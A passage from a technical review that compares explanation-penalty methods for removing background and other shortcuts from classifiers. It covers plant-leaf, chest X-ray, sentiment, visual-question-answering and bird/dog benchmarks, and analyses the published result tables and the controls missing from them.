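Heo and colleagues repeated the test with more methods, three-channel images and a small network. They filled the background with the average of all pixels in the training images, as in the harsher fill above. The average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, healthy and infected, so the accuracy on the better group can be calculated from the other figures. The first two columns show means and standard deviations over three runs.

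| Method | Average | Worst group | Better group (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 54.8 ± 1.3 | 87.8 |
| G-DRO | 74.2 ± 5.8 | 58.0 ± 4.6 | 90.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.4 | 76.6 |
| CDEP | 67.9 ± 10.3 | 54.2 ± 24.7 | 81.6 |
| Avg-Ex | 76.3 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 88.1 |
| PGD-Ex | 79.8 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 | 81.1 |
| IBP-Ex | 76.6 ± 3.5 | 73.8 ± 1.7 | 79.4 |
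| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 76.7 ± 2.8 | 82.1 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 83.3 |

The gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worse group by 13 points and lowered it on the better group by 11, so the average hardly moved. In the lesion images, a shift of the threshold could produce this pattern without any change in the network's use of the patch. The pattern is better evidence of such a change in the leaf images, because a filled background pushes a network that uses the background towards one answer. The unpenalized network's large gap between the groups fits such a push, and the penalized network's smaller gap fits a weaker one. The original gap could also arise because infected discs far outnumber healthy ones in the data. Accuracy on the unaltered images would help separate the two causes, but Heo and colleagues do not report it for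 the leaves.

The gradient penalty did not make the network better at telling the leaves apart. By the bell-curve calculation from the lesion section, with an ideal threshold the unpenalized network would score about 74 per cent on both groups, the gradient-penalized one about 73, PGD-Ex 80, and IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty 82. The last two exceed the 75 per cent that a perfect detector of visible spots would get, so they must have used other evidence in the leaves, unless the outline of the disc helps identify the class.

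Heo and colleagues' SmoothGrad attribution maps, drawn for a few training images, suggest why the gradient penalty lagged behind. The unpenalized network relied strongly on the background. The gradient-penalized network's map was entirely on the leaf but covered only a small area, which they attribute to over-smoothing, while the maps for IBP-Ex covered more of the leaf. The gradient-penalized network would look corrected from its map alone, yet its worst-group accuracy was about 12 points below that of the best method. CDEP's map still lay mainly on the agar, and its worst-group accuracy varied by almost 25 points between runs.

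Avg-Ex, which adds random noise during training, had done little on the half-image decoys, but here it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 10 points. Heo and colleagues suspect that the background features were spiky or unstable, so small disturbances could spoil them. Their PGD-Ex results support this, since any radius from 0.03 to 5 gave similar accuracy on the leaves, whereas a radius of 0.1 was nearly useless on the half-image digits. An equally good explanation is that the agar differs only slightly between healthy and infected discs, so a small radius would already cover the difference.

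When Ghitu and colleagues tested the leaf images again in 2025, the gradient penalty scored 64.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20.6, and Cert-R4 scored 82.3. One standard deviation around the gradient penalty's mean runs from 44 to 85 per cent, so some runs could match Cert-R4 while others could be worse than guessing. In Heo and colleagues' runs, the same penalty varied by less than two points, so its reliability on these images evidently depends on the rest of the training set-up. Someone who trains a single network needs a shifted test to know whether the run was good or bad, because the penalty can be small in both cases.

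### Noise in the background

Heo and colleagues also checked the constant fill by adding random noise at three strengths to the background of the test images. Each cell below gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Background | Unpenalized | Gradient penalty | PGD-Ex with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71.3 / 54.8 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 79.4 / 76.7 |
| Noise, N(0, 1) | 59.8 / 43.5 | 71.6 / 66.1 | 69.8 / 67.2 |
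| Noise, N(0, 10) | 57.4 / 38.1 | 68.7 / 53.4 | 69.5 / 60.6 |
| Noise, N(0, 30) | 55.8 / 22.0 | 56.1 / 34.8 | 67.5 / 50.8 |

If the second number is a variance, as it is in the definition of Avg-Ex, the standard deviations are 1, 3.2 and 5.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, even the weakest noise would have a standard deviation equal to the difference between black and white.

A network that ignored the background would score the same in every row. None of the three does, so background pixels still influence all of their answers and, by a strict standard, the penalty did not remove the shortcut.

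However, this influence does not necessarily mean that the network uses the agar as a clue. The constant fill already removes everything that distinguishes one disc's agar from another's, so any further loss of accuracy is a reaction to the noise itself. A network that had never learned to use agar could be just as sensitive to the noise, and the test does not include such a network as a control.

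The gradient penalty protected the network less as the background moved away from anything seen in training, as one would expect of a condition that holds only near the training images. Between the constant fill and the weakest noise, worst-group accuracy fell by 2 points for the penalized network and 11 for the unpenalized one. By the strongest noise, both had lost 33 points, and their average accuracies were practically equal at 56 per cent, not far above guessing.

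The average accuracy of the network trained with PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty drops by 10 points at the weakest noise and then stays nearly level. As the noise grows stronger, its worst-group accuracy falls from 67.2 to 50.8 per cent, so accuracy on the better group must have risen from 72 to 84 per cent. Stronger noise seems to push this network towards one answer while leaving its ability to classify by the leaf largely intact. The network has an advantage in this test because its training included the worst changes to the background pixels that the search could find within a radius of at most 5.

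For someone who wants to use the classifier in a field, it may not matter much whether the model learned a shortcut or is simply fragile, since both lead to wrong answers when the surroundings change. But soil, sky and other leaves are not random noise, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to accuracy in the field.

### New sites and instruments

Few researchers have trained networks with an explanation penalty and then tested them on images from another site or instrument. In the lesion and leaf comparisons, the training and test images come from the same collection, and the test images differ only by an edit or by how the researchers group them. Retinal photographs, microscope images and breast MRI would suit such tests because equipment and procedures vary between hospitals and laboratories, but none has an established one. Chest X-rays and tumour scans are a partial exception,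 which the next section covers.

Editing the background cannot replace testing at a new site, because a new site changes the specimen too. All the beet images show one variety, lit by eight halogen lamps at a fixed distance and recorded by one sensor. A different lamp would change the colour of the leaf as well as the agar, and masking the agar would not correct the leaf. Similarly, no mask could separate a colour cast from the clothing in Dembinsky and colleagues' images. If the healthy and infected discs had been scanned in separate sessions, a small drift in the lamps would affect both the leaf and the agar, and a network penalised for using the background could still detect the drift in the leaf.

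A corrected network can also fail at a new site for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that an ordinary camera does not record separately. On a sensor with a narrower range, it would lose this legitimate evidence, and its accuracy would fall even if it still ignored the agar.

A useful test would therefore need more than one accuracy figure from the new site. Suppose the unpenalized network scores 99 per cent in the original laboratory and 70 per cent on leaves from a field, while the penalized one scores 95 and 80. The ten-point advantage in the field would show that the penalty helped, but not how much of the penalized network's remaining 15-point drop is due to the agar, because light, variety and leaf age have also changed. If a network trained on field images reached only 82 per cent on the same leaves, most of that drop would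 be due to the difficulty of the task, and the penalized network would have little left to gain. If it reached 95, the penalized network would still have room to improve, and pasting field leaves onto agar would show whether the agar still affects its predictions.

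## When attributions and accuracy do not improve together

On the leaf images, the penalty moved the attributions onto the leaf and reduced the drop in accuracy when the background changed. The change in attributions may not have caused the smaller drop, though. In several studies that measured attributions and accuracy on the same networks, using explanation penalties or related methods, one often improved without the other.

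### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the assumption that a network that generalizes well attributes its predictions to the right anatomy. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on two tasks built from public chest X-rays. The first is to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In training, 90 per cent of the patients with an enlarged heart come from PadChest and 90 per cent of the others from NIH. In the validation and test sets, these proportions are reversed. The second task is to detect pneumonia, and the confounder is whether the X-rays pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front. This direction is linked to the disease in the same 90 per cent proportions, which are also reversed in the test.

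For the hearts, a circular mask excludes the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. For pneumonia, the allowed region consists of boxes around the signs of disease. Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using these masks:

- The gradient penalty is the original version, with summed log-probabilities.
- GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which avoids the cancellation at *p* = 0.5.
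- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the allowed region and penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of the shuffled and the original image.
- The adversarial method has the same aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart.
- Masked training, the control, simply trains on the shuffled copies.

They measured AUROC on the reversed test and the overlap between the attribution map and the allowed region. To compute the overlap, they selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the region contains, then divided the number of selected pixels inside the region by the number of pixels that were selected, in the region, or both. The table gives means over ten runs, with overlaps computed from input-gradient attribution maps.

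| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
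| Unpenalized, no confounder in the data | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.17 |

On the hearts, GradMask and ActDiff greatly improved the attributions but recovered only 0.03 or 0.04 of the 0.23 in AUROC lost to the confounder. Masked training recovered slightly more without improving the attribution map at all. The overlaps should also be compared with chance. If the allowed region covers a share *a* of the image, a random map has an overlap of about *a*/(2 − *a*), which is 0.43 for a region covering 60 per cent. The unpenalized network's overlap of 0.40 may therefore be no better than chance.

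On pneumonia, the method with the best accuracy was not the one with the best overlap between attributions and the boxes. ActDiff had the highest AUROC, but its overlap was lower than the unpenalized network's by all three attribution methods in the study (input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion). GradMask had the best overlap, with roughly 29 per cent of its top pixels inside the boxes against 18 per cent for the unpenalized network, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. Its advantage in overlap disappeared when the researchers measured it by occlusion.

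GradMask's 0.49 is still much better than the unpenalized network's 0.20. A network that used only the view would score 0.10 on the reversed test, so the unpenalized network relied heavily on the view. A score near 0.5 could come from a network that learned nothing, or from one whose evidence from the lungs roughly balances its evidence from the view. Testing on images with the training mix of views would distinguish the two, because the first network would score 0.5 and the second much higher.

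The view is a confounder that is hard to mask out, because it changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and abdomen. A network can have all its attribution inside the boxes and still recognize the view from the pixels there. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot exclude confounders inside the mask. In their synthetic task, the network had to count crosses while a shape in a bottom corner revealed the answer. That confounder was in a separate part of the image, and runs with better attributions did have better AUROC.

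The gradient penalty did not change the attribution maps, and the AUROC on pneumonia did not change either. The penalty may have been too weak, because the search for its weight stopped at 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1000.

None of these runs shows whether the position of the boxes mattered. Training ActDiff with boxes borrowed from other patients would test this. If it still reached 0.68, the gain would come from the disruption that shuffling causes rather than from information about where the disease is. This is plausible because ActDiff lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the data contained no confounder, so it interferes with learning even when there is no shortcut to remove.

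### Sentiment classifiers that hide the evidence

In text, people can usually mark the words that justify a label more easily than the words that should not matter. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added a loss that grows as the attributions depart from a set of marked words, called the rationale. They tested the classifiers on film, business and product reviews from four other sources.

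They used three attribution methods for training. The first uses the attention weights of the model's top layer. Each transformer layer recomputes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words, and attention weights are the weights in this mixture. The second, attention rollout, combines these weights across all layers. The third multiplies each input by its gradient. To check the results, they also computed attributions with methods not used in training, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model.

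They tried two ways of balancing the losses. Joint training adds the explanation loss to the classification loss, with the weight chosen by classification performance. Constrained training requires the explanation loss to be almost as low as a model can get it when ignoring the classification task.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, for review sentences like those in training and for the other four sources. The score for the other sources is the mean of their four published averages. The last two columns show how well the attributions agree with the rationales on held-out sentences. This agreement is the probability, times 100, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so 50 is chance. Each figure is based on 15 runs.

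| Training | F1, same source | F1, other sources | Agreement, trained attribution | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.4 | 90.1 | – | 57.5 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 94.3 | 91.0 | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 90.9 | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 94.1 | 90.4 | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 94.5 | 89.8 | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 |
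| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 88.1 | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.6 | 82.0 | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 |

Training top-layer attention made it agree well with the rationales but hardly changed the DecompX attributions. Every layer below the top mixes information between words, so the top-layer vector for "brilliant" also contains information from the rest of the sentence. The model can therefore put its top-layer attention on "brilliant" and still base its answer on unmarked words, a dependence that is hidden in the sense used for images. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed this by measuring agreement at each layer, and found that joint training with attention changed it only at the top.

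Rollout and input times gradient cover the whole model, so they are less likely to miss evidence the model uses. Joint training hardly affected these attributions. Only constrained training did, and with rollout it raised the DecompX agreement from 57.5 to 81.3, which is good evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. But F1 fell by 3 points on the original source and 2 points on the other sources. With input times gradient, F1 fell by 8 points on the other sources, and on one set of film reviews the standard deviation between runs was 15 points.

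The small gains from joint training, at most 0.9 points on average, cannot come from greater reliance on the marked words, because analysis with DecompX showed no increase in that reliance. Ferreira and colleagues note that the explanation loss mainly reduced the number of runs that generalized badly, as an ordinary regularizer might. Training with randomly chosen words as the rationale would show whether the marks contribute anything.

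These results are weaker evidence about removing shortcuts than about explanations in general. The other review sources differ in length, style and subject, and Ferreira and colleagues identify no particular word that misleads the classifier, so there may have been few shortcuts to remove. They also obtained the training rationales with a heuristic. Their constraint is extreme because the model may use only the marked words and loses any information from the surrounding context. A milder constraint might reduce accuracy less.

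### Question answering with irrelevant hints

In visual question answering, accuracy on a shifted test improved a great deal even when the hints about where to find the answer were useless. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020, *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*) studied two methods that had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose most common answers differ between training and testing. HINT trains the model so that its sensitivity to image regions ranks them in the same order as their importance to people. SCR penalizes the model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the most influential region.

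Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with misleading hints. In one version, they replaced each region's importance score with 1 minus that score, so that the model learned to favour the regions people had ignored. In others, they drew the scores at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQA v2 is a related dataset whose usual answers are the same in training and validation.

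| Method and hints | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Zero-answer penalty, no hints | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

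Almost all of the gain remained. The versions with different hints were right or wrong on the same questions about 90 per cent of the time, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Human hints improved the attributions a little. For HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and human attention rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human hints and fell to about zero with inverted hints, though test accuracy was the same. Even with human hints, 70 per cent of HINT's correct answers depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

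Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the model forgetting which answers were common in training. "No" is the more common answer to yes/no questions in the VQA-CP training set, while "yes" is more common in the test set. HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41 to 65 per cent, but only from 12 to 14 per cent on counting questions and by 0.3 points on the rest. The published figures imply that yes/no questions make up about a third of the test and account for nearly all of HINT's gain. Any disturbance that weakens the bias toward "no" would raise test accuracy in this way. It would also lower accuracy on the training set and on VQA v2, and both fell with HINT.

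To test the explanation, they added a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. For an answer to which the model gives probability *p*, this term is −log(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to the raw score is *p*. It therefore pushes hardest against the answers the model already favours, which are often the common ones in training. When they applied it to only 1 per cent of the training questions, without hints, accuracy was 48.9 per cent.

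This control is unusually strong because it leaves the method unchanged and makes the hints wrong. But the conclusion depends on a test in which forgetting the usual answers raises the score, a weakness that *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found in VQA-CP more generally. The conclusion also does not apply to every explanation penalty. For example, the rule the network learned on Ross and colleagues' coloured squares depended on where the mask lay.

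Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the usual evaluations are unfair to these methods. VQA models often use image-region features extracted by another network, and these features frequently omit objects that people can see in the picture, so a hint pointing to a missing object cannot help. Their experiments show that grounding methods can be much more effective under corrected conditions. This objection concerns what the methods could achieve with better inputs, and it does not refute the explanation of the original VQA-CP gains.

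### Photographs with noise over the background

Heo and colleagues took their six classes of photographs from Salient ImageNet, a set of 52,521 ImageNet images in 232 classes, with masks for the regions relevant and irrelevant to the label. The six classes, which include gorillas, dragonflies and a species of fish, have about 600 images in total. They started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The table adds PGD-Ex to the earlier comparison between the unpenalized network and the gradient penalty.

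| Method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, noise on irrelevant regions | Drop | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 96.4 | 87.5 | 8.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3 | 82.2 | 6.1 | 52.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 93.8 | 90.2 | 3.6 | 58.7 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 94.6 | 93.8 | 0.8 | 65.0 |

The gradient penalty reduced the drop, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 8 points, probably in part because of over-smoothing, and this loss outweighed the gain. The combined method kept almost all of the accuracy on unaltered photographs, and the noise barely reduced its accuracy.

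The formula for relative core sensitivity is easier to interpret in terms of errors. Let *e*~C~ be the error rate with noise on the irrelevant regions and *e*~S~ the error rate with noise on the object. As long as the average accuracy is at least 50 per cent,

$$\mathrm{RCS} = 100\times\frac{e_S-e_C}{e_S+e_C}$$

so a score of 47.9 means that noise on the object leads to 2.8 times as many errors as noise elsewhere. The ratio is 3.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for the combined method.

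A network can raise this ratio by making fewer errors when the background is noisy or more errors when the object is noisy. The gradient penalty seems to have raised it by increasing errors on noisy objects. The score uses weaker noise than the table, so *e*~C~ should lie between the error rate on unaltered images and the rate in the noise column. For the penalized network that range is 12 to 18 per cent, which puts *e*~S~ between about 38 and 57 per cent. For the unpenalized network *e*~S~ is between 10 and 35 per cent. The penalized network scores higher on a measure of attention to the object even though it recognizes a noisy object less reliably.

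The test set is also small, with about 150 images (a quarter of 600). Each image accounts for 0.7 points, so the drops of 8.9 and 6.1 points differ by about four images. Heo and colleagues give no standard deviations for this dataset.

Noise on the background also resembles what PGD-Ex trains against, so part of its advantage may be a general resistance to noise. Training PGD-Ex with perturbations on a random region of the same size would measure that part. Replacing the backgrounds with those of another class would better test whether the network uses the background to classify images.

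### Changing the images instead of the attributions

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, replaced backgrounds. They used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and has test versions that put each object on a different background. In the hardest version, every background comes from the next class in the list, so a network that classifies by background will always predict that next class.

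They compared a penalty on the gradient outside the object with two ways of changing the training images. The first removes the object, fills the hole with a generative model and trains the network not to assign the result to the original class. The second keeps the object and label but shuffles the background pixels. Like Viviano and colleagues, they found that the original penalty, on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, performed poorly, so they penalized the gradient of the correct class's raw score instead.

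The table gives accuracy in per cent over three runs. "Attribution on the object" measures how well DeepLiftShap, which was not used in training, ranks the object's pixels above the background's. The last column shows how much the probability of the next class rises when that class's background replaces the original one.

| Training | Original images | Next-class backgrounds | Attribution on the object | Effect of the new background |
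|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 82.0 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 10.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 82.5 | 48.5 | 58.8 | 9.9 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 80.8 | 45.9 | 61.2 | – |
| Object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 | 7.4 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Both changes and the weak penalty | 81.9 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 6.8 |

Shuffling the background improved both the attributions and the shifted accuracy, while the strong penalty improved the attributions nearly as much but lowered the shifted accuracy. Across all the networks Chang and colleagues trained, attribution on the object explained about 40 per cent of the variation in accuracy on next-class backgrounds. It explained none of the variation on the original images, where the background is a useful clue.

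The last column helps separate removal of the shortcut from other benefits. Shuffling raised accuracy on next-class backgrounds by 5.8 points but reduced the effect of the background only from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing the object raised accuracy by 2.5 points and reduced the effect to 7.4. Most of the gain from shuffling therefore seems to come from recognizing objects better, which fits the higher accuracy on original images after shuffling. Chang and colleagues give the same interpretation and suggest that the extra images of each object help the network learn features that generalize. A control could add the same number of images with a random part shuffled.

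The penalty added little to the two changes. Without it, their combination scored 54.2 per cent on next-class backgrounds, and the 1.3-point difference is within the variation between runs.

### Birds, dogs and a second classifier

Waterbirds, a standard test of whether a classifier depends on the background, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. Most birds in training appear on the matching background. In the version that Chang and colleagues describe, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) used a version with different proportions.

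eX2L needs a background label for each image but no masks. It trains two ResNet-50 networks at once, one to recognize the bird and one to recognize the background, and adds a loss that grows as their Grad-CAM maps become more similar. If both networks rely on the same pixels, the bird classifier is probably using the background, so the loss pushes its map away from those pixels. Training takes about twice as long as for the unpenalized network.

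On Waterbirds, the unpenalized network had a worst-group accuracy of 23.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 21 points over three runs. G-DRO reached 86.0, and eX2L reached 85.1 to 87.5 depending on how it measured the similarity of the maps. But eX2L draws its training images equally from every combination of bird and background, while the unpenalized network uses them in their original proportions. In preliminary runs with 11 similarity measures, worst-group validation accuracy was 80 to 86 per cent with balanced sampling and 16 to 53 per cent without it. The obvious control would be an unpenalized network with balanced sampling, which might well come close to 86 per cent.

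The study also measures the distance between the network's average representations of land images and water images, which does not depend on heat maps. This distance was 144 for the unpenalized network, 128 for G-DRO and 20 for eX2L. The eX2L network evidently keeps far less information about the background, yet its worst-group accuracy is at most 1.5 points higher than G-DRO's. A network can keep background information without using it to classify images.

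Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures, is a harder test for eX2L. In its hardest version, each breed appears on two backgrounds in training and on different backgrounds in the test. The table shows accuracy over three runs.

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
| G-DRO | 77.7 ± 2.2 | 54.4 ± 1.4 |
| DANN (best of the other baselines) | 76.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
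| eX2L, mean absolute error | 82.2 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 81.4 ± 7.5 | 64.3 ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 76.1 ± 4.5 | 54.1 ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | 74.2 ± 6.6 | 46.1 ± 11.9 |
| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | 60.8 ± 24.1 | 38.0 ± 36.1 |

The best version leads by 11 points on the worst group. Balanced sampling might explain the result on Waterbirds, but it cannot explain this one, because resampling cannot put a breed on a background where it never appears in training. G-DRO uses the same sampling and does no better than the unpenalized network. The heat maps also improve, and the eX2L network's attribution is concentrated on the dog's ears and body, although the maps come from Grad-CAM, which the training loss controls.

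eX2L's lead over DANN is still uncertain, because it is only about one and a half standard errors, with three runs and deviations of about 9 points. The five versions of eX2L average 53.8 per cent on the worst group, slightly below the unpenalized network, so the result depends on choosing the right similarity measure. Mean absolute error, the measure that produced the lead, also had the best worst-group accuracy of the five on Waterbirds and on coloured digits, so someone could have chosen it before running this test. On an easier version of Spawrious, G-DRO did better than eX2L, with 90.3 per cent against 88.1.

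Medina and colleagues could apply the control from the question-answering study by training the second classifier on random background labels, so that its heat maps no longer mark the background in particular. If the dog classifier's worst-group accuracy stayed near 66 per cent, the gain would come from forcing the two classifiers' heat maps apart, not from information about the background.
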